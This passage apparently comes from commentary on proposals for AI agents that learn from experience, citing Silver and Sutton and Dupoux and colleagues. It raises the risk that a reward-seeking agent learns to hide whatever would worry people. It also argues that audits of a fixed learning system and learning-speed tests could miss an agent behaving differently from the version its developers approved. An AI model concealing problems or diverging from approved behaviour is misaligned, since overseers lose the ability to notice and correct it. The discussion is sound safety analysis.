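This works only if people notice the problem in time and can still change the reward. An agent that gets more reward when people seem satisfied could learn to hide whatever would worry them. Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any self-improvement. That delay applies to drug trials but not to an agent that learns mainly by writing and running software.

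Dupoux and colleagues worry that the agent's internal signals could stop matching what they were meant to track, as happens with addiction in animals. They suggest auditing System M and giving people a way to restrict it. M's fixed rules should be easier to inspect than a changing network, but they only control when and from what the agent learns, so checking them would not show what A and B had learned.

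Their proposed tests don't fill this gap, because they would measure how quickly an agent learns, for instance by counting the attempts it needs to master a new video game or the hours of speech it needs to learn a language. An agent could do very well on both and still behave differently from the version its developers approved.
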